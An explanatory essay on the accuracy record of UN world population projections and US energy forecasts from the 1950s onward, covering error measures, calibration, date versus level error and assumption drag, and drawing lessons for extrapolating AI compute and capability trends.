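# What the error record of population and energy projections implies for AI trend extrapolation

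## What is a trend projection, and how is it scored?

A trend projection extends the past course of a measured quantity into the future. A forecaster measures a population or a country's energy use over a number of years, calculates how fast it has been changing, makes an assumption about how that rate will behave, and uses it to calculate a figure for a later year. The time between making the projection and the year it describes is its lead time. The United Nations has published projections of world population since the early 1950s, many with lead times of 30 years or more. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistics agency of the Department of Energy, has published its *Annual Energy Outlook* since 1982. Enough of the target years have now passed for researchers to check many of these figures against what happened.

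People who want a date for advanced AI (roughly, systems that match humans at most intellectual work) use the same method. Some extend the trend in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Others extend scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems, or the time horizon measured by METR, an evaluation organisation. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Forecasters then choose the level at which they think advanced AI begins and read off the year. Most of those years are still in the future, so most of the dates can't be scored yet. Population and energy differ from AI, but their older projections can be checked against what happened. For example, anyone with a table of population estimates can score the UN's 1958 projection for the year 2000.

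### Projection and forecast

Strictly, a projection is a calculation of what follows if stated assumptions hold, and a forecast is a best estimate of what will happen, including every change the forecaster expects. Ahlburg and Lutz (1999) pointed out in *The need to rethink approaches to population forecasts* that a projection in this sense cannot be wrong unless it contains an arithmetic error. If a demographer assumes two children per woman and calculates correctly, the result is what follows from that assumption, however many children women actually have.

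The demographer Nathan Keyfitz described how the distinction between projections and forecasts arose in *The Social and Political Context of Population Forecasting* (1984). P. K. Whelpton, who pioneered the method, had called his figures "estimates". Then the birth rate rose unexpectedly in the mid-1940s, and the official figures were visibly wrong. Demand was too strong for the agencies to stop publishing, but they did not want the public to conclude that census counts were as unreliable as figures for future population. Calling the future figures "projections" shielded the agencies from blame. Users still read them as forecasts, reasonably assuming that a census bureau was unlikely to publish assumptions it considered implausible.

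EIA still makes this disclaimer. Its *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) says that the modelled outcomes "are not predictions of what will happen" and that readers should not treat even the central case (long called the Reference case, now the Counterfactual Baseline) as the most likely one. Yet EIA also lists governments, industry and trade associations among the users of these numbers, and it compares its old projections with outcomes, most recently in its *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026).

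Ahlburg and Lutz thought it fair to score a projection as a forecast, because an agency that picks one central projection out of endlessly many must be picking the one it finds most likely. That seems right for population. The distinction matters more for energy, because EIA's reference case assumes that current laws stay unchanged and that tax credits expire on schedule. New laws have generally lowered energy intensity, the energy used per unit of economic output, so EIA expects its reference case to overestimate it, and users who know this can correct for it. In practice, most researchers still score the central number. Keilman (1998), in *How Accurate Are the United Nations World Population Projections?*, made no distinction between projections and forecasts. Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting*, acknowledged the difference but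 treated EIA's reference case as a best estimate. A utility that builds a power station based on the number loses the same money if it is wrong, whether it was called a projection or a forecast.

### The arithmetic of steady growth

If a quantity starts at $Q_0$ and grows by a fixed fraction $g$ each year, then after $t$ years it stands at

$$Q(t) = Q_0\,(1+g)^t, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \log Q(t) = \log Q_0 + t \log(1+g).$$

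The second form is the equation of a straight line. On a logarithmic scale, where equal steps up the axis stand for equal multiplications, steady growth appears as a straight line whose slope gives the growth rate. Extrapolating means extending that line beyond the data. The doubling time is $\ln 2 / \ln(1+g)$. For slow growth, this is roughly 70 divided by the percentage growth rate, so a quantity growing at 2% a year doubles in about 35 years. A quantity that doubles every six months quadruples in a year.

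The trouble with the ruler is that a small error in its angle grows with distance. EIA's 2026 outlook has the US economy growing at 1.7% a year to 2050 in the central case and 2.2% in the high-growth case. Suppose a planner relies on the high figure and the central one comes true. With the economy set at 100 at the start:

| Lead time | Projected (2.2%) | Actual (1.7%) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
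| 5 years | 111.5 | 108.8 | +2.5% |
| 10 years | 124.3 | 118.4 | +5.0% |
| 25 years | 172.3 | 152.4 | +13.0% |
| 50 years | 296.9 | 232.3 | +27.8% |

An error of half a percentage point a year in a projected growth rate makes little difference over five years, but more over longer periods. Keilman found that the growth errors in the UN's world projections were smaller than that, averaging 0.13 percentage points a year over the first five years of a projection and 0.31 points in years 15 to 20. A projection with errors of these average sizes throughout, all in the same direction, would be about 4% out after 20 years.

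### Scoring a single number

The basic measure is the percentage error, which is the projected value minus the actual value, divided by the actual value and multiplied by 100. A positive error means the projection was too high. In 1958 the UN projected 6.28 billion people for the year 2000. The National Academies' *The Accuracy of Past Projections* compares this with an actual population of 6.06 billion, which gives an error of +3.6%.

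The "actual" figure of 6.06 billion was itself an estimate that the UN made in 1998, and the UN often revises such estimates. Between 1951 and 1996, it changed its yearbook figure for world population in 1950 seventeen times. So a projection can be wrong on the day it is published because it starts from a mistaken present value, which is called a baseline error. In *The Accuracy of Past Projections of U.S. Energy Consumption*, O'Neill and Desai (2003) separated baseline error from error in the trend and from year-to-year fluctuations (a cold winter, a jump in the oil price) that no trend model tries to predict.

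The errors of many projections can be averaged in two ways. Bias is the average of the percentage errors with their signs kept, so overshoots and undershoots offset each other. The mean absolute percentage error is the average with the signs dropped. If four countries have errors of +10%, −8%, +6% and −4%, the bias is +1% and the mean absolute percentage error is 7%. The two measures can also differ widely in real data. For country populations projected 30 years ahead, the National Research Council's *Accuracy of Population Projections from the 1970s to the 1990s* (2000) reports a bias of +5.8% and a mean absolute percentage error of 17.2%. Which measure matters depends on the user. For school planners in a single country, the mean absolute percentage error matters more, because an opposite error in another country's projection doesn't make their own more accurate.

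Percentage errors are asymmetric, which matters when quantities grow fast. A projection of a positive quantity can be too high by any percentage but too low by at most 100%. Projecting double the true value gives an error of +100% and projecting half gives −50%, though most people would call these equally bad. For energy prices, Kaack and colleagues therefore used the natural logarithm of the projected value divided by the actual value, which gives +0.69 and −0.69 in these two cases.

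It also helps to compare a projection's error with that of a simpler method. The National Research Council made this comparison for official population projections by extending each country's previous growth rate unchanged. Over 20 years, the official projections had about two-thirds as much absolute error as this simple extrapolation, and about a third as much as assuming no population change. The demographers' extra work therefore reduced error by about a third compared with extending the trend, which is perhaps less than one would hope.

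### Errors that cancel

Forecasts of a total usually look more accurate than forecasts of its parts. The National Academies notes that population projections for some countries were off by more than 50%, while errors in the world total mostly stayed under 4%. The same happens across sectors of an economy. *An Evaluation of errors in US energy forecasts* examined five-year forecasts made between 1982 and 1998 and found a mean percentage error of 0.1% for total energy consumption, but the forecasts for industry were 5.9% too high on average and those for transport 4.5% too low.

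Errors can also cancel when two projected quantities are multiplied. Energy consumption equals GDP multiplied by energy intensity. O'Neill and Desai found that EIA's consumption projections 10 to 13 years ahead had an average error of only about 4%, while the GDP projections behind them were more than 15% too high and the energy intensity projections more than 15% too low. If GDP is exactly 15% too high and intensity exactly 15% too low, projected consumption is only about 2% too low (1.15 × 0.85 ≈ 0.98). O'Neill and Desai noted that fixing only one of the two would make the consumption projections worse. In this example, correcting only GDP would increase the error from 2% to 15%.

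Errors can also cancel over time. The UN's projection from base year 1965 had world population growing too slowly until 1975 and too fast afterwards. According to Keilman, the projected line crossed the actual one in 1980. Scored only in that year, the projection would have shown almost no error, even though its growth rate had been wrong throughout. A good score on a total is therefore weak evidence that the forecaster understood what was driving it, and the next total may be less accurate.

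### Scoring a range

A prediction interval is a range with a stated probability of containing the outcome, such as an 80% chance that the figure will lie between 140 and 165. A single outcome cannot show whether 80% was the right number, but many outcomes can. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fell inside the stated intervals. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so 80% intervals should contain about 80% of outcomes. If only 11 of 20 such intervals contain the outcome, coverage is 55% and the forecaster was probably overconfident. A well-calibrated forecaster would score that low only about once in a hundred times if the outcomes were independent, but often they aren't. One oil shock can push a dozen energy series out of their ranges together, so those misses are closer to one piece of evidence than to twelve.

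Calibration alone is too easy to achieve, since a forecaster can always widen the intervals until enough outcomes fall inside. Forecasts are therefore also judged on sharpness, which is how narrow the intervals are. If two forecasters each catch 16 outcomes out of 20, one with intervals of ±5% and the other with ±20%, the first has told people much more. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, proposed maximising sharpness subject to calibration, which puts calibration first. *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies* (2024) points out that a forecast that puts all its probability on one value is perfectly sharp but likely to be badly calibrated. Any single-number projection, taken literally, is a forecast of that kind.

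Published prediction intervals tend to be too narrow. One reason, given in Chatfield's *Prediction Intervals* (1998), is that models tend to fit the data they came from better than they predict new data, and the usual formulas treat the fitted model as correct. An empirical prediction interval instead uses the spread of the forecaster's own past errors at the same lead time. Suppose the middle 80% of an agency's ten-year errors ran from −6% to +9%, and its new ten-year projection is 100. If 100 turns out to be 9% too high, the actual value is 100/1.09, or about 92. If it is 6% too low, the actual value is 100/0.94, or about 106. The interval is therefore 92 to 106, which extends further below 100 than above it because the agency has tended to project too high. The method relies on the agency's future errors resembling its past ones.

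The high and low variants that agencies publish beside a central projection usually have no probability attached, so strictly speaking they have no calibration to check. Ahlburg and Lutz observed that users still often treat them as confidence intervals, and questioned whether agencies could expect otherwise.

### Level error and date error

So far every error has been vertical: how far off the quantity was in a given year. That is the level error. One can also measure sideways and ask how many years early or late the quantity reached a given value, which is the date error. For steady growth the two are linked by

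$$\text{date error in years} = \frac{\ln(\text{projected}/\text{actual})}{\ln(1+g)}.$$

If a projection is 10% too high and the quantity grows at 2% a year, the projected date for reaching any given value is 4.8 years too early. If the quantity doubles every year, the date is about seven weeks too early, and if it doubles every six months, about 25 days. An error by a factor of two always shifts the date by one doubling time, which is 35 years at 2% annual growth and six months for the fastest of these trends. This is an advantage for anyone extrapolating a fast trend in AI, because being wrong by a factor of two about how much training compute advanced AI requires moves the date by only one doubling time.

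Fast growth does not protect a projected date from an error in the growth rate. Suppose a threshold is ten doublings away, or about a thousand times the present level. If the projection assumes a doubling time of six months, it puts the threshold five years away. If the true doubling time is eight months, the threshold is reached after six years and eight months, so the projected date is 20 months too early. For a threshold twenty doublings away, the error would be 40 months. Scored by level at the five-year mark, the same projection is 466% too high. Someone who wants to discredit the projection will therefore quote the level error, while its author will quote the date error.

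If growth stops, the date error may be undefined. US energy consumption has stayed between 88 and 99 quadrillion British thermal units for about 30 years, according to EIA figures. If someone had projected 110 for a year when the actual figure was 95, the level error would be an unremarkable +16%, but the date error would be undefined because consumption has never reached 110.

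## How accurate were population projections, and what caused the errors?

Most of the people who will be alive in 20 years are alive now, and a census has probably counted them. This gives demographers a large advantage in projecting population that far ahead, and their projections of the world total have been good. Their projections for single countries have been much worse. For decades, demographers also kept overestimating births and underestimating gains in life expectancy.

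### The cohort-component method

A cohort is a group of people born in the same period. The cohort-component method carries each cohort forward in time by applying assumptions about births, deaths and migration, the three components of population change.

The demographer starts from a base population, divided by sex and five-year age group. Suppose it contains one million women aged 25 to 29. The demographer assumes that 99.5% of them will survive the next five years, which leaves 995,000, and that 10,000 more women will arrive in the country than leave. The projection for five years later has 1,005,000 women aged 30 to 34. The demographer does the same calculation for each of the other groups, using survival rates that fall steeply at high ages.

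Only the youngest group can't be projected from a younger one, so the demographer calculates it by multiplying the number of women in each childbearing age group by an assumed birth rate. At 100 births a year per 1,000 women, a million women in their late twenties have about 500,000 children in five years. The children born to women of all these ages, minus those who die, make up the new group aged 0 to 4. The projected population of all ages is then the starting point for the next five years, and the demographer repeats the procedure until the target year.

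The UN does this for nearly every country and adds up the results. Keilman notes that the UN's projections from the 1950s to the 1980s came in up to four versions with different fertility assumptions, but nearly always used a single mortality assumption. Until the round that started from 1990, the UN assumed no future migration for most countries.

### Why totals are predictable for about a generation

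In a 20-year projection, a wrong assumption about births affects only the number of people under 20. If they make up a third of the projected population and the demographer has assumed 10% too many births, the total is only about 3% too high. The number of people already alive changes slowly. The National Academies cites World Bank projections from 1998 in which about half of the people then alive would still be alive in 2050, when they would make up a third of the world's population. After a generation, errors in births begin to compound, because the projection also has the wrong number of parents.

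The age structure also gives a population momentum, meaning that it keeps growing for decades after fertility has fallen to the level at which each generation just replaces itself. For example, in a country where every woman has had two daughters and nobody dies before 80, there might be 20 million girls under 20, 10 million women aged 20 to 39, 5 million aged 40 to 59 and 2.5 million aged 60 to 79, or 37.5 million in all. If each woman has only one daughter from now on, the 20 million girls will grow up and have 20 million daughters, while the 2.5 million oldest women die. The female population will reach 55 million after 20 years, 70 million after 40 and 80 million after 60, where it will stay, at more than double its original size. A demographer can calculate this growth in advance from the ages, but not from the total population and its recent growth rate alone.

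### The world total

In 2000, a panel of the National Research Council, the research arm of the National Academies, carried out the most thorough check of these projections. The UN's projections of world population in 2000, made from 1958 onward, were all too high, by 2.8% on average. The largest error was 7%, in the 1968 projection, and the smallest was 1%, in the 1996 projection. All but the 1968 projection were within 4%. The National Academies notes that a 4% error after 40 years is no larger than the share of people that some national censuses may miss.

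The projections look less accurate when judged only on growth. The 1968 projection had world population rising from about 3.3 billion in 1965, its base year, to 6.49 billion in 2000, an increase of 3.2 billion. The actual increase was about 2.7 billion, 16% less than projected. This is a harsher test than the error in the total, and arguably a fairer one, because the starting population was already known.

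The 1958 projection was only 3.6% too high for 2000, but much of that accuracy was luck. Keilman compared its assumed birth and death rates with the actual rates between 1950 and 1990. On average, the projection assumed 5.5 too many births and 7 too many deaths per thousand people each year. Either error alone would have made the projection badly wrong within a few decades. Together they mostly cancelled out, leaving the projected growth rate about 0.15 percentage points too low over those years.

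The UN's first two projections, from the early 1950s, were less accurate. They started from too small a population and projected growth that was too slow. This was partly because demographers had underestimated China's population by about 100 million until the 1953 census results arrived.

### Countries and age groups

The country projections that make up the world total were much less accurate. The National Research Council evaluated nine sets of them, made between 1972 and 1994 by the UN, the World Bank and the US Census Bureau. The table gives their mean absolute percentage errors, the errors that would have remained if every projection had started from the right population, and the errors of a simple rule that assumes each country will keep growing at its rate over the previous five years.

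| Lead time | Official projections | With baseline error removed | Previous growth rate extended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 4.8% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| 10 years | 6.9% | 5.0% | 5.7% |
| 15 years | 9.4% | 7.5% | 9.4% |
| 20 years | 12.2% | 10.4% | 14.5% |
| 25 years | 14.2% | 12.6% | 18.9% |
| 30 years | 17.2% | 15.6% | 22.6% |

The simple rule starts from the correct population, so its errors should be compared with the middle column. At five years, the demographers were barely more accurate than the rule. At 30 years, their error was about 30% smaller than the rule's, because by then it mattered that they knew the age structure and expected birth rates to change. The comparison somewhat favors the rule, because the panel gave it growth rates from 1998 estimates, which were better than the data forecasters had at the time.

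A minority of bad projections raised these averages. The median error was about 2% at five years and rose by about 2 percentage points every five years after that. Ten years ahead, eight in ten projections were within 10% of the current estimate. Thirty years ahead, one in ten was more than 30% too high and one in ten was more than 20% too low.

Projections were more accurate for countries with larger populations. The National Academies reports an average error in 20-year projections of 19% for countries with under a million people and 4% for those with 100 million or more. Forecasters took more care over the large countries, which held about 60% of the world's people, and this made the world total more accurate. Errors were smaller for industrial countries than for developing ones. The Middle East and North Africa had the largest errors, at almost 25% in 25-year projections, mainly because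 of migration.

The errors were also largest for young children and the elderly. Projections for major world regions were within about 2% for people between about 15 and 64. For Europe and Northern America combined, 15-year projections had 12% too many children under five and 12% too few people aged 80 and over. Keilman reports that some 15-year forecasts by national agencies in industrial countries were up to 30% too high for children under five and 15% or more too low for women over 85. He concluded that these forecasts of age structure were useful for perhaps 10 to 15 years. The same projection was therefore far less reliable for planning primary schools or nursing homes than for estimating the future workforce.

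The pattern did not hold for every country. Projections for China had too few children and too many old people, while those for India and the United States had too few of both.

### What caused the errors

Apart from arithmetic mistakes, all error in a cohort-component projection comes from the base population or from the assumed births, deaths and migration. The National Research Council used regressions to estimate how much of the variation in error between countries each source explained on its own.

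In five-year projections, baseline error explained 55% of the variation and fertility explained 4%. In 30-year projections, baseline error explained 12% and fertility 27%. Migration explained between 25% and 32% in projections of 10 to 30 years. Mortality never explained more than 6%.

Baseline errors could be very large. Before Nigeria's census of November 1991, demographers expected a population of about 123 million, and Keilman reports that the census found 88 million. If the census was right, a projection starting from 123 million was 40% too high from the start. But the census may have been wrong, since Nigerians have argued about their census counts for decades, according to Data For India's *Population projections and their track record*. In most of the projections the panel studied, the base population was off by at least 20% for five to eight countries.

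The panel also found that poor projections of fertility or life expectancy had often started from a wrong estimate of the current level. These wrong estimates accounted for half of the error the panel could explain in each kind of projection. But correcting the base population alone would have made the projection worse for about a third of countries, because the error in the base population had been offsetting a mistake in the assumptions.

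Wrong fertility assumptions cause larger population errors at longer lead times for two reasons. The assumptions themselves become less accurate, with an average error of 0.4 children per woman after five years and 0.8 after twenty. Projecting too many or too few births also makes the projected number of potential parents wrong a generation later. A wrong death rate at 80 doesn't affect later births, since people of that age have no more children.

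The panel found that migration errors, by contrast, were about as large five years ahead as 25 years ahead, because most came from sudden events that forecasters could not foresee at either distance. Forecasters got the direction of net migration wrong in 38% of cases. These errors mattered little for most countries, because few people moved, but they mattered more where workers suddenly moved to the oil states or refugees fled wars and often came back. In a few small countries, net migration exceeded 5% of the population a year. Migration doesn't change the world total, because one country's emigrants are another's immigrants, which is one reason the world total was easier to project than the populations of individual countries.

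Most of the error, however, came from countries that had no major upheaval. The panel defined a "demographic quake" as a change of at least 2.5 percentage points in annual population growth from one five-year period to the next. Two dozen countries had one between 1970 and 2000, including Kuwait, Liberia, Lebanon and Bosnia. The average projection error for these countries was two to three times that for the others, but removing them lowered the overall average by only one or two percentage points.

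### The missed baby boom

The best-known failure in population forecasting came before the UN's first projection. By the 1930s, American birth rates had been falling for more than a century, and women were having little more than two children each. The demographer Whelpton and his colleagues expected growth to fade out within a few decades, with the population still well below 200 million. Contrary to this forecast, the birth rate rose in the mid-1940s. Agencies at first had reason to treat the rise as temporary, since couples had postponed children during the Depression and the war. But fertility kept rising, to about 3.7 children per woman in 1957, and the population passed 200 million in 1967.

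The cohort-component method did not prevent this error. It correctly calculates what follows from a given birth rate, but demographers have to supply that rate, and these demographers assumed the recent trend would continue. Knowing who was already alive helped them project the number of adults in 1960 but hardly helped with the number of children.

Forecasters then made the opposite mistake. Birth rates in Europe and Northern America began to fall sharply around 1965, and the UN was slow to adjust its projections. Keilman found that the projections from base years 1965 and 1970 overestimated Europe's annual births by about three and two per thousand people, respectively, and that the overestimate for Northern America was larger still. Forecasters use the term "assumption drag" for keeping an assumption after the data no longer support it. Doing so can be reasonable, because nobody can tell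 at first whether a departure from a trend will last, and a forecaster who treated every fluctuation as a new trend would make different errors. But it makes projections least accurate just after a turning point, when users need them most.

### Too many births and too little gain in life expectancy

For most of the world after the 1960s, the turning point was the fall in fertility. In the late 1960s, women worldwide had nearly five children on average. The UN's 1968 projection correctly included a large fall but underestimated it, putting the average at 3.3 by the late 1990s when it was about 2.8. According to the National Research Council, fertility assumptions for individual countries were too high by 0.1 children per woman after five years and by 0.3 after twenty. The exception was sub-Saharan Africa, where long projections assumed too few births.

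The error on mortality was even more consistent. Keilman examined ten UN projections made between 1958 and 1990, and every one assumed too high a world death rate in every period he could check. The first was by far the worst. Later ones came closer, but the UN was still slow to recognize how fast life expectancy was rising. World life expectancy rose from 55.9 years in the late 1960s to 63.0 in the late 1980s. The UN's 1988 projection, made more than halfway through the late 1980s, still put life expectancy for that period at 61.5. The 1990 projection put it too high, at 63.9.

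The Soviet Union and Sub-Saharan Africa were exceptions. Soviet life expectancy stagnated after 1970, and fell for men, although every projection had assumed it would rise. In Sub-Saharan Africa, where AIDS was spreading and economies were weak, 20-year projections of life expectancy were almost five years too high, according to the National Academies.

Deaths were easier to project than births where the data were good, as one might expect, since everyone dies exactly once while the number of children varies. For Northern America, Keilman found an average error of 3 per thousand people in the birth rate and 0.6 per thousand in the death rate. For the world as a whole, the two errors were almost equal because demographers knew so little about mortality in Africa and Asia in the 1950s.

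The two errors partly offset each other in the total population, because the projections had too many children and too few old people. This probably weakened the pressure to correct the assumptions. Better theory might have helped, but demographers had little of it. In 1982 Keyfitz reviewed about ten theories of why populations grow or shrink, including the effects of education, urbanisation and prosperity on family size, and concluded that they had not improved forecasts.

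### Accuracy at the same lead time

Newer projections of the year 2000 were more accurate than older ones, but they also had less far to look. To find out whether demographers had become better at their work, one has to compare projections with the same lead time. The National Research Council's figures for countries allow this for four sets of UN projections:

| Made in | Base population | 5 years | 10 years | 15 years | 20 years |
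|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 4.1% | 6.2% | 9.3% | 11.3% | 13.4% |
| 1980 | 3.2% | 5.0% | 6.5% | 8.7% | 11.6% |
| 1984 | 3.6% | 4.6% | 6.7% | 9.2% | 10.7% |
| 1994 | 1.5% | 3.3% | 4.1% | – | – |

The panel found only weak evidence that forecasting had improved since 1970. The ten-year error more than halved between the 1973 and 1994 projections, but the error in the base population fell even faster, as more countries held censuses and surveys. After the panel adjusted for baseline error, lead time and the kinds of countries involved, the errors in the UN projections of 1973, 1980 and 1984 were within half a percentage point of each other. The 1994 set was about one point better than average, but this is uncertain because the panel scored it against UN estimates made only four years later, which may have contained some of the same mistakes.

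Keilman was more favourable, finding a clear tendency towards greater accuracy. Much of the disagreement comes from the periods studied. His series begins in 1951, when the UN had hardly any data on Africa, and forecasters did improve in those early years. Keyfitz found that UN projections made in the late 1960s had about two-thirds the error of those made in the late 1950s.

Keilman's own figures for world birth rates show less steady progress at a fixed lead time. Ten to fifteen years ahead, projections from base year 1950 (made in 1958) were too high by 1.7 births per thousand people. The error was 1.5 for base year 1960, 3.8 for 1965, 2.5 for 1970 and 0.7 for 1975. The largest error came from the forecasters working just before birth rates fell fastest, not from the crudest methods or the poorest data. Keilman also reports that detailed studies of a few countries found only a weak link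 between more sophisticated methods and smaller errors.

On balance, demographers have become better at measuring current population and fertility, but there is little evidence that they have become better at predicting changes in fertility rates.

### The record up to the 2020s

The UN's projections of world population have remained accurate. Our World in Data's *The UN has made population projections for more than 50 years* (2023) compared revisions since 1968 with the UN's latest estimates for the years up to 2020. Most were within 1% or 2%, including those made three or four decades ahead. The article's claim that none was more than 5% off seems slightly too generous, because the 1968 projection of 6.49 billion for 2000 was still more than 6% too high after the UN raised its estimate of the actual population to 6.09 billion.

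Errors this small are close to the limit of what anyone can measure. For 2023, the UN's estimate of world population was 66 million (0.8%) above the US Census Bureau's. India, the most populous country, completed its last census in 2011. Data For India found that the UN's projections five or six years ahead had come within about 1% of each of the last three Indian census counts. Without a newer count, demographers are in effect checking projections of India's population in the 2020s against other projections.

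Accurate national totals can also hide persistent local errors. India's official forecasters missed the same three national counts by only 1% to 2%, but their 2006 projections for 2011 were more than 6% too low for both Tamil Nadu and Bihar. They have also substantially overestimated Kerala's population since the 1980s, and had not corrected the error after thirty years.

Projections have also continued to overestimate fertility, now in countries where it was already low. In South Korea, the extreme case, UN revisions in the 2010s assumed that fertility, then around 1.2 or 1.3 children per woman, would slowly recover. By 2023 it had fallen to about 0.7, little more than half of what the UN had expected. The shortfall in births hardly affected the country's total population at first, because a year's births are less than 1% of it. But it will reduce the number of school-leavers in the late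 2030s, and later the number of parents.

### The moving peak

Revisions to the UN's long-range projections show how much these assumptions matter at long lead times. In 2019 the UN projected a population of 10.9 billion in 2100, still growing. Its 2022 revision was the first to project a peak within this century, at around 10.4 billion in 2086. Our World in Data's *Peak global population and other key findings* (2024) reports that the 2024 revision moved the peak to just under 10.3 billion in 2084. The UN now expects about 10.2 billion people in 2100, as the Los Angeles Times' *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion* (2024) reported, and the head of its Population Division put the chance of a peak this century at about 80%. The UN noted that its new figure for 2100 was about 700 million lower than it had projected a decade earlier.

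Some economists think the UN's population projections are still far too high. In August 2026, Jesús Fernández-Villaverde of the University of Pennsylvania and a co-author at Northwestern University projected a peak of 9 billion in 2056. According to a Chinese news report, 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026), they estimate that world fertility has already fallen to about 2.2 children per woman or less, around the level needed to replace each generation. They also found that the long-term fertility trend was still downward in 219 countries and territories, with no clear sign of levelling off in any of them.

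Their peak is 13% lower than the UN's and comes 28 years earlier. The dates differ so much because a population grows very slowly near its peak, so a small change in the assumed birth rate moves the peak by many years. The two projections agree closely enough for estimating how many schools or power stations the world will need, but not for predicting when its population will start to shrink.

UN fertility assumptions have been too high more often than too low, which gives the lower projection some support. But the total in 2100 depends heavily on Africa. African women now have almost four children each, down from almost seven in the 1970s, and Our World in Data reports that the UN expects fewer than three by 2050 and about two by 2100. Long projections for sub-Saharan Africa have instead tended to assume too few births, so the global bias may be a poor guide to the error in the region that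 matters most.

The UN Population Division still lists the 2024 revision of its projections as the latest. The revision due in 2026 will come out in 2027, partly because of cuts in foreign aid, according to *World Population Day 2026 offers little cheer* (2026), from The Overpopulation Project, which campaigns for smaller populations. The cuts also interrupted the Demographic and Health Surveys, the best source on births and deaths in many poor countries that do not register them reliably. The International Union for the Scientific Study of Population has since revived the programme, but The Overpopulation Project expects surveys to become less frequent. If so, forecasters will know less about current fertility in the countries where it is highest, and baseline error, where they had made the most progress, may start to grow again.

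## Why did the energy forecasts of the 1960s and 1970s overshoot?

Energy forecasters lack the demographers' advantage of starting with people who are already alive. They know fairly precisely how much fuel a country used last year, but households and firms can change their habits and equipment within a decade or two. American forecasters of the 1960s and 1970s therefore relied heavily on past growth, and nearly all projected far too much energy use for 2000.

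In *What Can History Teach Us?*, Craig, Gadgil and Koomey (2002) marked actual consumption in 2000 on a chart from a 1979 Department of Energy review that summarised dozens of these forecasts. The mark fell at the very bottom of the range. They give actual consumption as 103 exajoules in most of the paper and 105 in one place (an exajoule is a million trillion joules). The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Monthly Energy Review* (2018) gives 98.8 quadrillion British thermal units, or 104 exajoules, which is a fair figure for scoring the forecasts. It covers primary energy, so it includes the heat that power stations lose when they turn fuel into electricity.

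### Dupree and West's 201 exajoules

The last official US energy forecast before the 1973 oil embargo was *United States energy through the year 2000*, an Interior Department report by Dupree and West (1972). They projected that energy use would grow 3.6% a year, reaching 201 exajoules in 2000.

The starting value can be worked out from figures of the time. According to Risser (1973), the United States used 72.1 quadrillion British thermal units in 1972, 4.9% more than the year before. Consumption in 1971 was therefore 68.7 quadrillion, or 72.5 exajoules. Growth of 3.6% a year for the 29 years to 2000 gives

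$$72.5 \times 1.036^{29} \approx 72.5 \times 2.79 \approx 202,$$

which matches the published figure apart from rounding. The growth rate that actually occurred was

$$\left(\frac{104}{72.5}\right)^{1/29} - 1 \approx 1.25\%.$$

The projected growth rate was nearly three times the actual rate. Consumption doubles in about 20 years at 3.6% and in about 56 years at 1.25%. Over 29 years, the first rate multiplies consumption by 2.79 and the second by 1.43, so the projected level was nearly twice the actual one. Over 50 years, the levels would have differed by a factor of three. The error is larger if one counts only the growth, since Dupree and West projected an increase of about 129 exajoules, four times the actual increase of about 32.

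The projection was already well off within a few years. Lane (1977), in *Consensus Forecast of U.S. Energy Supply and Demand to the Year 2000*, a review for Oak Ridge National Laboratory, gives the intermediate values:

| Year | Projected (exajoules) | Actual (exajoules) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 85 | 76 | +12% |
| 1980 | 101 | 82 | +23% |
| 2000 | 201 | 104 | +93% |

The United States first used 101 exajoules in 1999, so the projected date for that level was 19 years too early.

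An assumption of 3.6% annual growth was not extravagant in 1972. EIA's figures show average growth of 3.4% a year from 1950 to 1970 and more than 4% a year in the 1960s, so Dupree and West had allowed for some slowing from the 1960s rate. Other forecasters agreed with them. Lane collected 14 forecasts that assumed historical growth would continue, and their average for 2000 was 203 exajoules. These 14 forecasts were not much better evidence than one, because the forecasters had mostly extended the same trend.

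After the embargo, forecasters lowered their figures, but not by enough. *United States Energy Through The Year 2000 (Revised)* (Dupree, 1975) allowed for higher prices and new government policies but still projected 172 exajoules, about 65% too high. Lane thought 127 to 158 exajoules a suitable range for 2000, but actual use was well below it. In 1975, the physicist Edward Teller proposed a target for economical energy use of 179 exajoules. Demographers were similarly slow to revise outdated assumptions after the baby boom, a problem known as assumption drag.

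### Starr's two extrapolations

Dupree and West's projection treated energy use as growing steadily with time. The engineer Chauncey Starr instead plotted US energy use against gross national product, a measure of the country's total output, and found that the points for the decades after the Second World War lay close to a straight line. He then assumed that output would keep growing at its past rate and used the line to estimate how much energy that would require. But the economy grew more slowly than before, and after 1973 energy use no longer rose in step with it.

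Energy use and economic output can rise together for decades simply because nobody has had much reason to use less energy per dollar of output. A close fit between them over 25 years is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that an economy needs a certain amount of energy for each dollar of output.

Starr also extrapolated the share of primary energy used to generate electricity. That share had been growing by 2.6% a year (in relative terms, not percentage points), and if this continued, it would reach 50% by 2000. The actual share was 33%. At the same growth rate, the share would have gone from 50% to 100%, the maximum possible, in another 27 years. According to Craig and colleagues, Starr did not consider where the trend might reach its limit.

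He could have worked out from the 100% limit that the trend had to end, but not when. The share fell behind the trend long before it approached that limit. To do better, he would have needed to know what people used electricity for and how much more of it they were likely to want.

Air conditioners had spread through the Sacramento valley since the 1960s, and by the late 1970s nearly every household had one. The California Energy Commission concluded that this source of growth was almost exhausted and that electricity demand would probably grow more slowly. It was right, as Californian homes used about as much electricity for air conditioning in 1999 as in 1975. The argument could have failed, as Craig and colleagues point out, if people had built larger houses or kept them cooler, but it rested on a reason for the trend to end.

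Errors in a total and in a share can also multiply. A planner in the 1970s who combined Dupree and West's total with Starr's share would have expected power stations to use about 100 exajoules of fuel in 2000, nearly as much energy as the whole country used that year. Power stations actually used about 34 exajoules, so the planner would have provided for about three times what they used.

### More elaborate methods

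Forecasters with better models mostly made the same mistakes. In May 1972, Associated Universities, a research organisation, divided US energy use into 27 sectors, projected a trend for each one and adjusted the trends for possible saturation. Its projected total for 2000 was 187 exajoules, about 80% too high. Lane notes that the study did not consider how high energy costs might affect demand. This omission affected all 27 sectors, so projecting them separately helped little.

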